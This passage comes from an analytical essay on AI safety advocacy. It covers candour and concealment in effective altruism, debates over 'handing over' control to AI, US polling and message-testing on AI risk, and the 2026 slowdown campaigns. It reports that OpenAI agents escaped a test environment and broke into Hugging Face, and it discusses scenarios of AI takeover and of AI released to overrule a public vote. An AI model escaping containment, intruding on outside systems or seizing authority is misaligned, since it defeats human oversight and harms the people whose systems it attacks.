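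Karnofsky's post supports the essay's description of how people in the field reasoned, because he held almost exactly the combination of views that Leahy and Alfour had reported. It also weakens their accusation, because he stated those views under his own name and gave his reasons. The essay doesn't establish how many others kept quiet. The conversations behind it were private, and Leahy and Alfour themselves wanted a halt to become the mainstream position. Andrea Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, had led policy work at their company.

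"Lying" is also too strong a word for much of what they describe. An advocate who sincerely thinks safety tests are worthwhile meets Micah Schwartzman's duty of sincerity when she argues for them, even if she would prefer to halt AI development. She breaks that duty if a senator asks whether development should stop and she says no in order to seem reasonable.

### What bluntness costs

MIRI made the sharpest turn towards candour. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, but in March 2023 he wrote in TIME that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter raised the essay at a White House briefing the next day, and people in the room laughed.

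MIRI decided that the public was more willing to listen than its staff had assumed. In its communications strategy, published in May 2024, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It said it had "opted out of the political theater" and would be "direct and blunt and honest".

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urged others to do the same in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so mentioning extinction with embarrassment teaches them that the idea is embarrassing. In his view, speakers are more likely to get a serious hearing if they treat extinction as a serious threat that worries many people, including Nobel laureates.

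Soares also described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest worry they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

This is some of the best testimony that advocates withhold their views, because Soares was in the room and had asked the guests to be frank. But he named nobody and said he was not free to share all the details of such dinners. Some of the guests may have believed that weapons proliferation was the more urgent danger. Soares also had a book coming out with Yudkowsky, bluntly titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He cited early readers' praise for it as further evidence that bluntness works, but people who agree to read such a book and praise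 it are hardly a fair sample of officials.

The Center for AI Policy, whose 2024 model bill openly proposed permits and emergency powers, fared worse. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the movement's usual donors had declined to keep funding it and that without new money it would close within about a month. He then published a series of posts arguing that funders paid for too much research on AI governance and too little advocacy for it. He complained that good proposals had nobody to draft them as bills or argue for them in Congress.

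Other groups may have learned from this to ask for less, but Green-Lowe's account can't show that funders objected to the Center's frankness. They might have thought the model bill was badly drafted or the group was ineffective. MIRI has been even blunter and has survived, though it has also had money from other donors. The grantmakers' written reasons for refusing the Center would be much better evidence than the complaint of a director who was trying to save it.

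Some members think the movement misjudged the public from the start. In a comment on its forum, Gaensbauer wrote that effective altruists had "direly underestimated the public", while groups such as PauseAI had not. He quoted Kerry Vaughan, a former effective altruist, telling those who remained that "now is not the time for moral cowardice."

### The case for restraint

Advocates may speak carefully out of cowardice, but many are unsure which policy is right. A worldwide halt might prevent a catastrophe, but a halt that covered only American companies might pass the lead to less careful developers. A halt that lapsed after a year might be followed by a rush as companies used the chips they had stockpiled. If an adviser thinks a moratorium has a 40% chance of doing more good than harm, and incident reporting a 90% chance, she isn't hiding anything by spending a half-hour meeting on incident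 reporting.

A congressional aide who covers banking and broadband as well as AI can't check every claim his visitors make, so he decides whom to trust partly by how sensible they sound. A visitor who opens with human extinction may lose his attention before she gets to the clause on auditors, which she knows better than anyone else he will meet that month. The laughter at the White House in 2023 shows that this risk was real, though the subject was much less familiar then.

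Coalition partners have their own reasons to prefer restraint. A children's charity that wants safer chatbots, for example, won't want every press conference to become a debate about the end of the world. Cass Sunstein's argument suggests that joint statements limited to common ground deceive neither side if both know why the other has joined.

The strongest practical argument for quiet advocacy is that it helps avoid polarisation. Once voters associate a cause with one party, politicians in the other find it harder to support. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill lists a backlash from the right over SB 1047, one from the left over the movement's billionaires, and one from the technology industry over the firing of Sam Altman in 2023. Advocates whose largest donors give mainly to Democrats have good reason to work quietly with staff of both parties, because a loud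 campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

These considerations can justify an advocate's choice of subject, but not a misleading answer to a direct question. They also weaken as the danger approaches. An advocate who expects AGI in 2050 has time to spend ten years building trust, but one who expects it in 2028 may never get to use that trust. Restraint can also change an organisation, because a group that hides its strangest concern to hire well-connected staff may later find that they don't share it and that the people who did have left.

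Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a different objection to quiet influence. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, keeping research secret, and favouring people worried about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants. He did not accuse his colleagues of selfishness, but he argued that outsiders can't see motives and that the world has strong defences against groups that seem to be gathering power.

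Ngo's argument explains why a fellowship programme can look sinister even if each fellow behaves perfectly. It also weakens part of the case for restraint, since an advocate who keeps quiet to protect her credibility may lose far more of it when a journalist reports what she left out. Ngo suggested that the community work harder on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. Bluntness alone wouldn't be enough, since MIRI is completely open about wanting an international regime to control advanced chips, and many people would still see that as an enormous transfer of power.

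### "EA-adjacent"

Many people who work on AI policy now avoid the name "effective altruism". They often call themselves "EA-adjacent", which usually means that they share some of the movement's ideas and have many friends in it but do not claim membership. This can be accurate, since someone may have read the books and taken a grant but disagreed with much of what she heard at the conferences.

MacAskill's memo quotes a list by Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker in the movement, of prominent people in AI safety whom he considers "at the very least EA-adjacent". It includes the founders or leaders of METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and FAR.AI, along with Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. All of them had posted or commented on the movement's forum. Posting there is weak evidence of belonging, since people also go there to argue, and the classification is Parikh's, not theirs. Still, the list shows that insiders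 can readily see a network that an outsider reading the organisations' websites might miss.

The same memo describes people in AI safety who treat effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that will fade away. But when MacAskill showed his draft to long-standing members who now focus on AI, they told him of their "intense love of EA" and said they were just busy. He also observed that much of the analysis by people in or near the movement happens in person, on private Slack channels or in shared documents. Critics are therefore right that the public record leaves out much of what these people think, though the same is true of most professions.

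MacAskill blames a "PR mentality" that took hold after FTX collapsed, in which people ask what is good for the movement's brand instead of which ideas are true and important. He thinks it failed even as public relations, because online debate declined and more people concluded that the movement was finished. He also calls it "corrosive to EA's soul", because people who stop making truth their main concern will end up working on the wrong things. He expects the movement to be controversial whatever it says, so he thinks it may as well say what it believes.

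This admission is valuable because MacAskill co-founded the movement and gains nothing by conceding that it has been guarded. But he criticises excessive concern for a brand and does not say that policy groups disguised their aims. His memo also shows how hard the habit of guardedness is to break. He wanted to give examples of effective altruists' achievements in AI safety but left many out because they were sensitive and he did not have permission to share them.

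People have stronger reasons for caution now that the Trump administration attacks the movement by name. Olvera complains that much of effective altruism "isn't speaking up" while officials and the media single it out. That silence is understandable, particularly for someone whose job depends on Republican offices, but Olvera argues that it leaves the public with the impression that the movement consists of its loudest members.

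The most awkward denials come from Anthropic. In March 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term and had the impression that it was somewhat outdated. Her husband, Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and had joined Anthropic two months earlier. Within days a pseudonymous post on the movement's forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently honest about their connection to EA*, cited the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were both excited about effective altruism and asked for donations to GiveWell-recommended charities. The post also noted that Dario Amodei was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge and had written for GiveWell's blog.

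Her phrase "not the expert" was misleading, because a reader would infer that she knew effective altruism only from a distance. A person can honestly stop identifying with a movement in eight years, and many did after FTX, but she could have said that she had once been enthusiastic and no longer used the label. Her answer fits the charge of undisclosed affiliation better than most of the evidence about policy groups does, though it concerns how a company executive described herself, not who paid for a campaign.

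Others at Anthropic have been much more open. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads work on the character of Claude, the company's AI model, has said on her website that she has been involved in effective altruism since about 2010. Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, announced on the movement's forum that he was leaving to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, yet he still put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits. A company trying to hide its employees' fears would be unlikely to want him to write that.

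### Handing the future to AI

In 2026 the argument moved from what advocates say about risk to what they ultimately want. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in September that utilitarians at AI companies might gamble with human survival for the sake of blissful machines. In November Connor Williams wrote that effective altruism had become too open to handing the future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its direction to an all-powerful AI, a view he calls "mainstream" in effective altruism.

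The words cover very different proposals, and someone may favour delegating tasks to AI but be appalled by the rest. An official who lets a model draft a budget can take the task back. A country that gives a superintelligence final authority that no later vote can revoke has given up self-government, even if everyone lives comfortably afterwards. Neither case involves human extinction, the outcome Hendrycks fears most.

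Hendrycks's evidence is clearest on the transfer of authority to AI. He cites Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who has worked at the think tank Forethought and has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he thinks would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly. Hendrycks also cites Tom Davidson, a senior researcher at Forethought, who has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by one human dictator, not with democracy, so someone could agree with Davidson's claim and still want neither kind of takeover.

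The case also rests partly on Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's paper on digital minds, which considers machines that could turn each unit of resources into far more happiness than people can. AI Frontiers, which published Hendrycks's essay, describes the paper's compromise as giving 99.99% of resources to such machines and 0.01% to humans. Humans might live extremely well on 0.01% of a galaxy, but Hendrycks worries about what happens if nobody can guarantee them even that share. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and a group of utilitarians releasing AI systems to overrule the vote because they consider it a serious mistake. He gives no example of anyone planning this.

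Estimates of how many people hold such views are little better than guesses. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The two estimates cover different groups and beliefs, so one can't be used to confirm the other, and neither comes from a survey.

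*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) opens with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote, that this was "not my preferred outcome". He thought it was the most likely outcome once superintelligence arrived, and better than everyone dying, which he feared most. It is disturbing that someone building the technology is resigned to this. But he didn't want a handover, and counting him as a supporter would overstate support for one.

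The dispute reached the newspapers on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources for the claim that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei answered the same day, writing that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that the suggestion was absurd. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he also said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security.

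The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams thinks those remarks, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* offers some support for this inference. It raises, as one possibility among several, an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people according to what the systems judged worth rewarding. A more striking example is a 2023 Anthropic slide, which Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes as picturing a "utopia ruled by God in a box".

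Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagreed, finding the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. He called the slide the closest thing to a contradiction he could find, but it was not Amodei's own statement, and Mowshowitz doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, has also disavowed a handover. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that giving AI systems irrevocable power over high-stakes matters calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now. The words "for now" leave the long-term question open, but Anthropic acknowledges that question publicly.

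Mowshowitz's own criticism is more damaging than the accusation of a secret plan. He argues that AI companies know people don't want a handover, but that the companies have no better idea of what to do once superintelligence exists. In his view, the only known option better than a handover is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, Amodei can sincerely reject a handover while running a company whose work leads towards one.

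Scott Alexander has defended the idea more directly. Zhou quotes him as writing that, given a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence, the only prompt people would need is "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." The condition is important because nobody knows how to build or recognise such a system. Alexander published the remark under his own name on a widely read blog, in an article titled *Against Against Handover*.

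Some effective altruists have taken the criticism seriously. A post on their forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, called Hendrycks's essay "excellent" and said members must be ready to answer it to be credible. The philosophical answer is that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality required of them. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are. That protects humans from replacement by machines, but it seems to allow people to care less about strangers of another nation or race, which most of Hendrycks's readers would also find repugnant.

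Members can also reply that utilitarianism is not the movement's creed. Hendrycks lists Karnofsky's marriage and job among Anthropic's ties, but an 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky, transcribed by Podchaser, advertised his "reservations about utilitarianism" as one of its topics. MacAskill has argued against steering towards any single utopia, because people don't yet know what the best future would be, and has said that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. These positions don't rule out an eventual handover, but they do make it misleading to infer a person's plans for humanity from their spouse or a former housemate.

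Émile Torres (2026) rejects this framing in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, arguing that most people in these circles hope to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers, rather than have separate machines inherit the world. Torres considers this just as dangerous for ordinary humans, and thinks that talk of AI successors lets its supporters off too lightly. Torres and Hendrycks and Williams cannot both be right about the goal. Both accounts rely on published writing by a few prominent people, and neither shows what a typical member believes.

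None of this evidence connects a particular bill to a handover of power to AI. The policy groups have campaigned for tests, incident reports and powers to stop dangerous models, all of which would help people keep control of AI. No document or witness so far shows an advocate supporting such laws to make sure the right machine took over, though someone who secretly wanted a machine government might do so for that reason.

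The accusers' own positions matter too. Williams describes himself as a software engineer who is "definitely not an Effective Altruist", and he leads a PauseAI group in Reno, Nevada. He has no special access to the movement's private conversations. He argues for a treaty banning superintelligence, and groups like his become the natural alternative if the public comes to see effective altruists as people who would surrender to AI. His articles are best judged on their quotations, which anyone can check.

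Hendrycks knows the people he describes much better because of his history with the movement, so his sense of what they believe deserves some weight. He also has ties to Anthropic's competitors. He has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 and no equity to avoid a conflict of interest. In 2025 he wrote a paper on superintelligence with Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta and is one of the rival executives warning against a handover. Mowshowitz thinks much of that warning reflects a line OpenAI promotes, and Anthropic's rivals had something to gain from the story in the month Anthropic sold shares to the public.

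The idea is not unique to effective altruists. Zhou cites a post in which Musk said that being a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence would be a good fate for humanity. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

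## Polls and experiments on public concern and framing

Advocates who soften their warnings about AI and advocates who call for bluntness both assume they know how the public will react. Polls and experiments can test those assumptions. They can also test the accusations that the movement's campaigning created Americans' distrust of AI and that its talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

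### Did donors manufacture distrust of AI?

In November 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was not organic. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" from EA donors, relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that they had spent over $1 billion. As evidence that the money had influenced public opinion, Sacks compared the United States, where 39% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, with China, where 83% did.

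The comparison is weak. Both figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey reprinted in Stanford University's AI Index. In the same survey, the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, even though the groups Sacks complains about work mainly in Washington. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022. People in China live under a government that promotes AI and censors its critics, so their answers are a poor guide to what Americans would think if nobody had campaigned.

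Newer surveys also find Americans unusually gloomy about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). It calls the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tend to fear it more (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This doesn't refute Sacks, since effective altruism is also strongest in wealthy countries. But some worries are common in places where the movement hardly exists. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across a different set of 37 countries.

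If a campaign had created the distrust, distrust should have risen with the campaign's spending and should centre on the dangers the campaign talked about. The Pew Research Center has the best record for checking the timing. (Its parent charity has given money to METR, which is at most a weak tie to the movement.) Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37% were more concerned in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. The figure rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

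Almost all of the increase therefore came in about eight months. Tech Brew (2025) links it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the December survey. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in TIME and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction appeared in the same months, so the increase alone doesn't show how much was due to ChatGPT and how much to the warnings.

The lack of growth in public concern after 2023 is much harder for Sacks to explain. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Pew's figure slipped from 51% to 50%. If the money were driving public concern, doubling it should have raised that figure. Sacks could reply that the early warnings had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or that Pew's question can't detect people who were concerned in 2023 and are terrified now. Much of the money also paid for technical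 research, which was never likely to change public opinion. That could help explain why concern didn't rise, but it further weakens his claim that the money shaped public opinion.

The total held steady, but concern within each party changed considerably. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points after 2023. By June 2026, the shares were 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. The campaign may have worked only on Democrats, but a Republican president who champions AI could easily have produced the same split without a grant-funded campaign. Republicans were also about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2021, which would be odd if the distrust had come from a network whose donors give mainly to Democrats.

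Other pollsters find similar unease. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The table shows some of the results he collected, along with a Politico poll that Forlini reports and an AP-NORC poll from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

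| Pollster and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew, June 2026 | Does the growing use of AI make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
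| Politico, September 2026 | How large is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

None of these pollsters belongs to the movement, so advocates can't have written the questions to suit themselves, though they could still have influenced the people who answered. Matthew Adelstein told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not about the dangers "the billionaires talk about". He is probably right about what people think of first, but the Quinnipiac and Politico polls show that most Americans also take the threat to human survival seriously when a pollster raises it.

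People have many reasons to distrust AI that are unrelated to any advocacy campaign. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a total of 23,000 jobs on one day in April, both citing their investment in AI. Pew found that 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of AI experts.

Sacks is therefore very unlikely to be right about most of the distrust, though polls can't rule out that advocates added to it. A better test would be to run advertisements in randomly chosen cities and compare opinion there with opinion elsewhere a few months later. Even if the advertisements changed opinion, "manufactured" would be a strange word for the result, because people persuaded by an argument really do hold the opinion.

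Forlini suggests that concern grew after the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. That may be right, but Forlini cites only a single Politico figure, which can't show a trend. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) does report a rise that September, when AI risk was suddenly getting wide news coverage. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

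### How wording changes the answer

Pew and Quinnipiac found similar shares of negative answers, 52% and 55%, but very different shares of positive ones, 9% and 34%. This is probably mainly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose. The questions also differed, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences. Someone could quote Pew to show that almost nobody likes AI, or Quinnipiac to show that a third of the country is optimistic.

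The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, provides a cleaner comparison in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. One question offered a choice between banning data centres in the respondent's area and allowing them with no rules specific to AI. The ban won by 57% to 21%. Another question kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative to data centres whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. This time 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails.

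A campaigner could truthfully say either that most voters want to ban local data centres or that most voters don't choose a ban, depending on which poll question they cite. Most voters prefer a ban to no rules at all, but most don't choose one when they are also offered the milder option of "guardrails". That term covered safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining, so a voter who cared only about retraining and a voter who feared a rogue superintelligence could both have chosen it.

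AIPI's most striking result has a similar weakness. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the standards option was described as stopping AI from making bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few serious opponents of regulation would describe their position that way. Voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by a smaller margin, 65% to 22%. Across eight framings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. This is good evidence that a majority wants some oversight, though not of how large that majority is.

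The 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" were agreeing with a statement that mentioned no drawback or alternative, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements. AIPI also recruited people through panels that anyone can join. Roser excluded such panels from his comparison because they can give badly biased results. The bias may be modest here, since 56% of AIPI's voters were more concerned than excited about AI, close to Pew's 52% in the same month.

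AIPI published the full wording of its questions, so critics can check them. It was less careful in its summary, where one heading claims that at least 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested. The same report gives 61% for government-led safety standards.

Opponents of regulation write slanted questions too. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting SB 1047, published a poll with a warning in its question that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of state bureaucrats. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few small start-ups risked such fines. More voters in the Chamber's poll opposed the bill than supported it, while AIPI's polls on SB 1047 found clear majorities in favour.

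### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of effective altruism often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms such as biased software and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Müller and Spielkamp, writing for AlgorithmWatch, make an argument similar to the editorial's.

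Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

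The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in June. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from these harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

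One result did suggest that headlines about existential risk distract from immediate harms. In May, they lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The effect fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and the estimate was slightly positive. The May result was probably a fluke, but it is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

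In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Mowshowitz accepts that the finding refutes the common claim about distraction. He also objects that Hoes publicized the study with the phrase "sci-fi doom", which at least suggests that she did not want to help people who fear extinction.

The experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading a few headlines, and years of frightening coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction as serious, whereas a Senate committee with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at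 the expense of present problems. The evidence now counts against critics' claim that extinction warnings make ordinary people care less about bias, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings influence what legislators and foundations work on.

### Testing which words persuade

Groups linked to effective altruism also use surveys to choose their words. Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 American adults short descriptions of different causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial version. For work on AI risk, the moderate version was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one said that AI "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the gap varied greatly between causes and was large for factory farming. There was no gap for pandemics, even though a pandemic description also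 mentioned the destruction of humanity, so mentioning human extinction does not automatically put people off.

A second test, with about 2,100 Americans, compared the movement's own terms. "Longtermism" was the least popular, with or without an explanation, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. In a third, with about 1,200 British adults, "AI safety" was among the most popular items, and Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would prefer even "effective giving" to "longtermism". It concluded that promoting AI safety directly might work better than promoting it through longtermism, but warned that these were small pilot studies. A critic could read this as advice to hide an unpopular philosophy, though many people who fear AI are not longtermists and have no reason to bring the philosophy up.

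Advocates have less to gain by hiding their fear of extinction than some of them seem to think. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Among those who explained their disagreement, the most common objection was that other problems mattered more, and only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

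How advocates argue for the risk also matters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried different arguments on about 500 people. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand were the most persuasive and the appeal to expert opinion was the least. Nate Soares, however, thinks it helps to mention that Nobel laureates are worried.

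People can agree that a risk is serious without acting on it. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, studied what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 it tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The method only ranks messages against each other, so fear of extinction could still be widespread.

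Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from this that campaigners should mobilise the public around harms people already care about, then use that support to push for safety tests, audits, liability and transparency rules that would also help to prevent catastrophes. They state their own motive openly in a footnote addressed to fellow members of the AI safety community: "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger."

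Of these message tests, this one comes closest to the strategy that critics allege, in which people who fear extinction campaign on something else. It also complicates the reply to Sacks, because if campaigners follow this advice, future polls showing that Americans worry about jobs and children will no longer be good evidence that the worry arose without their influence. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank where one of the paper's authors works, openly promotes the advice on its website as *AI risk communication for public mobilization*.

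The research firm Engagious tested a more open approach in July and August 2026, for a client it did not name. Conservatives and liberals in focus groups turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, children and data centres, moving on to catastrophic risks, and only then asking for regulation. People who hear the whole script therefore know about the fear of catastrophe before anyone asks for their support.

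In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals but not conservatives. In the second, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Seismic's low ranking for existential risk predates that incident, so it may be out of date. Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophes, so a campaigner could have won their support without mentioning catastrophic risk.

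Choosing words because they persuade is ordinary campaigning. It becomes concealment if the advocate doesn't believe the reason she gives, if the bill would do little about the harm she describes, or if she denies her other reasons when asked.

Message testing makes the second of these conditions the easiest to break, because the most popular message may have little to do with the bill. Suppose a hypothetical group, Sunlight on AI, finds that "Protect our jobs from AI" beats every other slogan, and prints it on leaflets for its Frontier AI Transparency Act. The Act would make companies publish safety plans and report incidents, which would not save anyone's job. Sunlight would be misleading its supporters even if its staff sincerely worried about unemployment. Seismic's advice carries this risk, since jobs was its strongest theme but safety tests and audits do almost nothing for employment.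 Its advice on children is easier to defend, because a duty to test chatbots before release could protect teenagers as well as prevent catastrophes. Promoting a law such as SB 53 with stories of teenage suicide would still be wrong, because that law only counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

Outsiders can compare published message tests with the bills that campaigners later promote, but many tests never become public. In an update on Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, David Moss of Rethink Priorities writes that his department has done many private projects for "different decision-makers" and typically cannot publish the results. A funder wanting to rebut the charge of concealment could publish the tests it paid for, along with the slogans its grantees then chose.

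## The campaigns of 2026 and the evidence of coordination

Between July and September 2026, slowing down AI became a major political issue in the United States. Critics of effective altruism say its members planned this. People worried about AI reply that the technology industry and the White House planned the later attacks on the movement. Both sides have found connections between the people they accuse, but friends and colleagues often act alike without any plan.

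### From a cyberattack to a White House memo

Proposals to slow AI down were circulating before the summer's most alarming event. In June, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic proposed a way to enforce and monitor an optional pause or slowdown. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

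On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that researchers from Redwood Research and METR later estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had no obvious reason to help the movement by admitting to the break-in, though a sceptic might discount the researchers' estimates because Open Philanthropy has funded Redwood and METR's predecessor. Two days after the disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI.

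The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July. It initially had 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

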